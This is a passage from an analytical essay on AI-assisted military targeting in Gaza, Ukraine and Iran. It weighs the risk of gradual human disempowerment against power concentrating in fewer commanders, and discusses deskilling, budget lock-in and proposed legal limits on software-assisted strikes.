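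The later steps of the argument go well beyond what these wars show. Ukraine still depends on its soldiers and taxpayers. Voters still matter too. According to O'Connor, even Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the confrontation with Iran probably contributed to their party's losses in the November 2026 midterms.

Kulveit and his co-authors base their argument on the incentives of the institutions that use AI, so it does not require AI to have aims. It is therefore compatible with the common and correct objection that these are narrow tools under military command, with no aims of their own. Lavender, for example, had no goal of producing a longer list and could not lower its own threshold.

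The objection does show that the wars better fit a different worry, that power will move from many people to a few. In Gaza, the commanders who set the threshold and the casualty limits could target many more people, while the analysts who might have questioned a name had less say. Control stayed with humans, but with fewer of them. This would be closer to the loss of control that Kulveit describes if commanders could no longer understand the system's output or manage without it.

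### What would be hard to undo

A change in the rules is the easiest to reverse, and Israel began tightening its casualty limits within a month of loosening them. In Ukraine, connecting a drone by cable or fitting it with a better radio gives control back to the pilot.

Skilled people are harder to replace. If an army disbands a targeting staff of 2,000 because 20 can run the software, it can't rebuild that staff in a week, and the new officers may never have put together a file by hand. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine, which takes practice. Dobos and colleagues discuss a related fear, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software gradually lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not test for this, and cadets who ignore the labels are unlikely to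 lose that ability.

Budgets also make software hard to remove. In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding (Hudson, 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

Mistakes can even increase reliance on software. After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. This is a good idea that might have saved the school, but if reviewers look only at the anomalies, software also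 determines what they check.

Commanders may also come to see the new pace as normal and any check as a delay. Adding reviewers would not be enough to change that, because the reviewers would also need evidence that the software has not already filtered and the authority to reject a target.

The law could discourage the highest volumes of strikes. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would have prohibited many of the attacks on junior suspects in their homes, depending on where the threshold was set. Shereshevsky concedes that states would struggle to agree on who counts as high-value, and that the defending side might respond by hiding more of its fighters among civilians.
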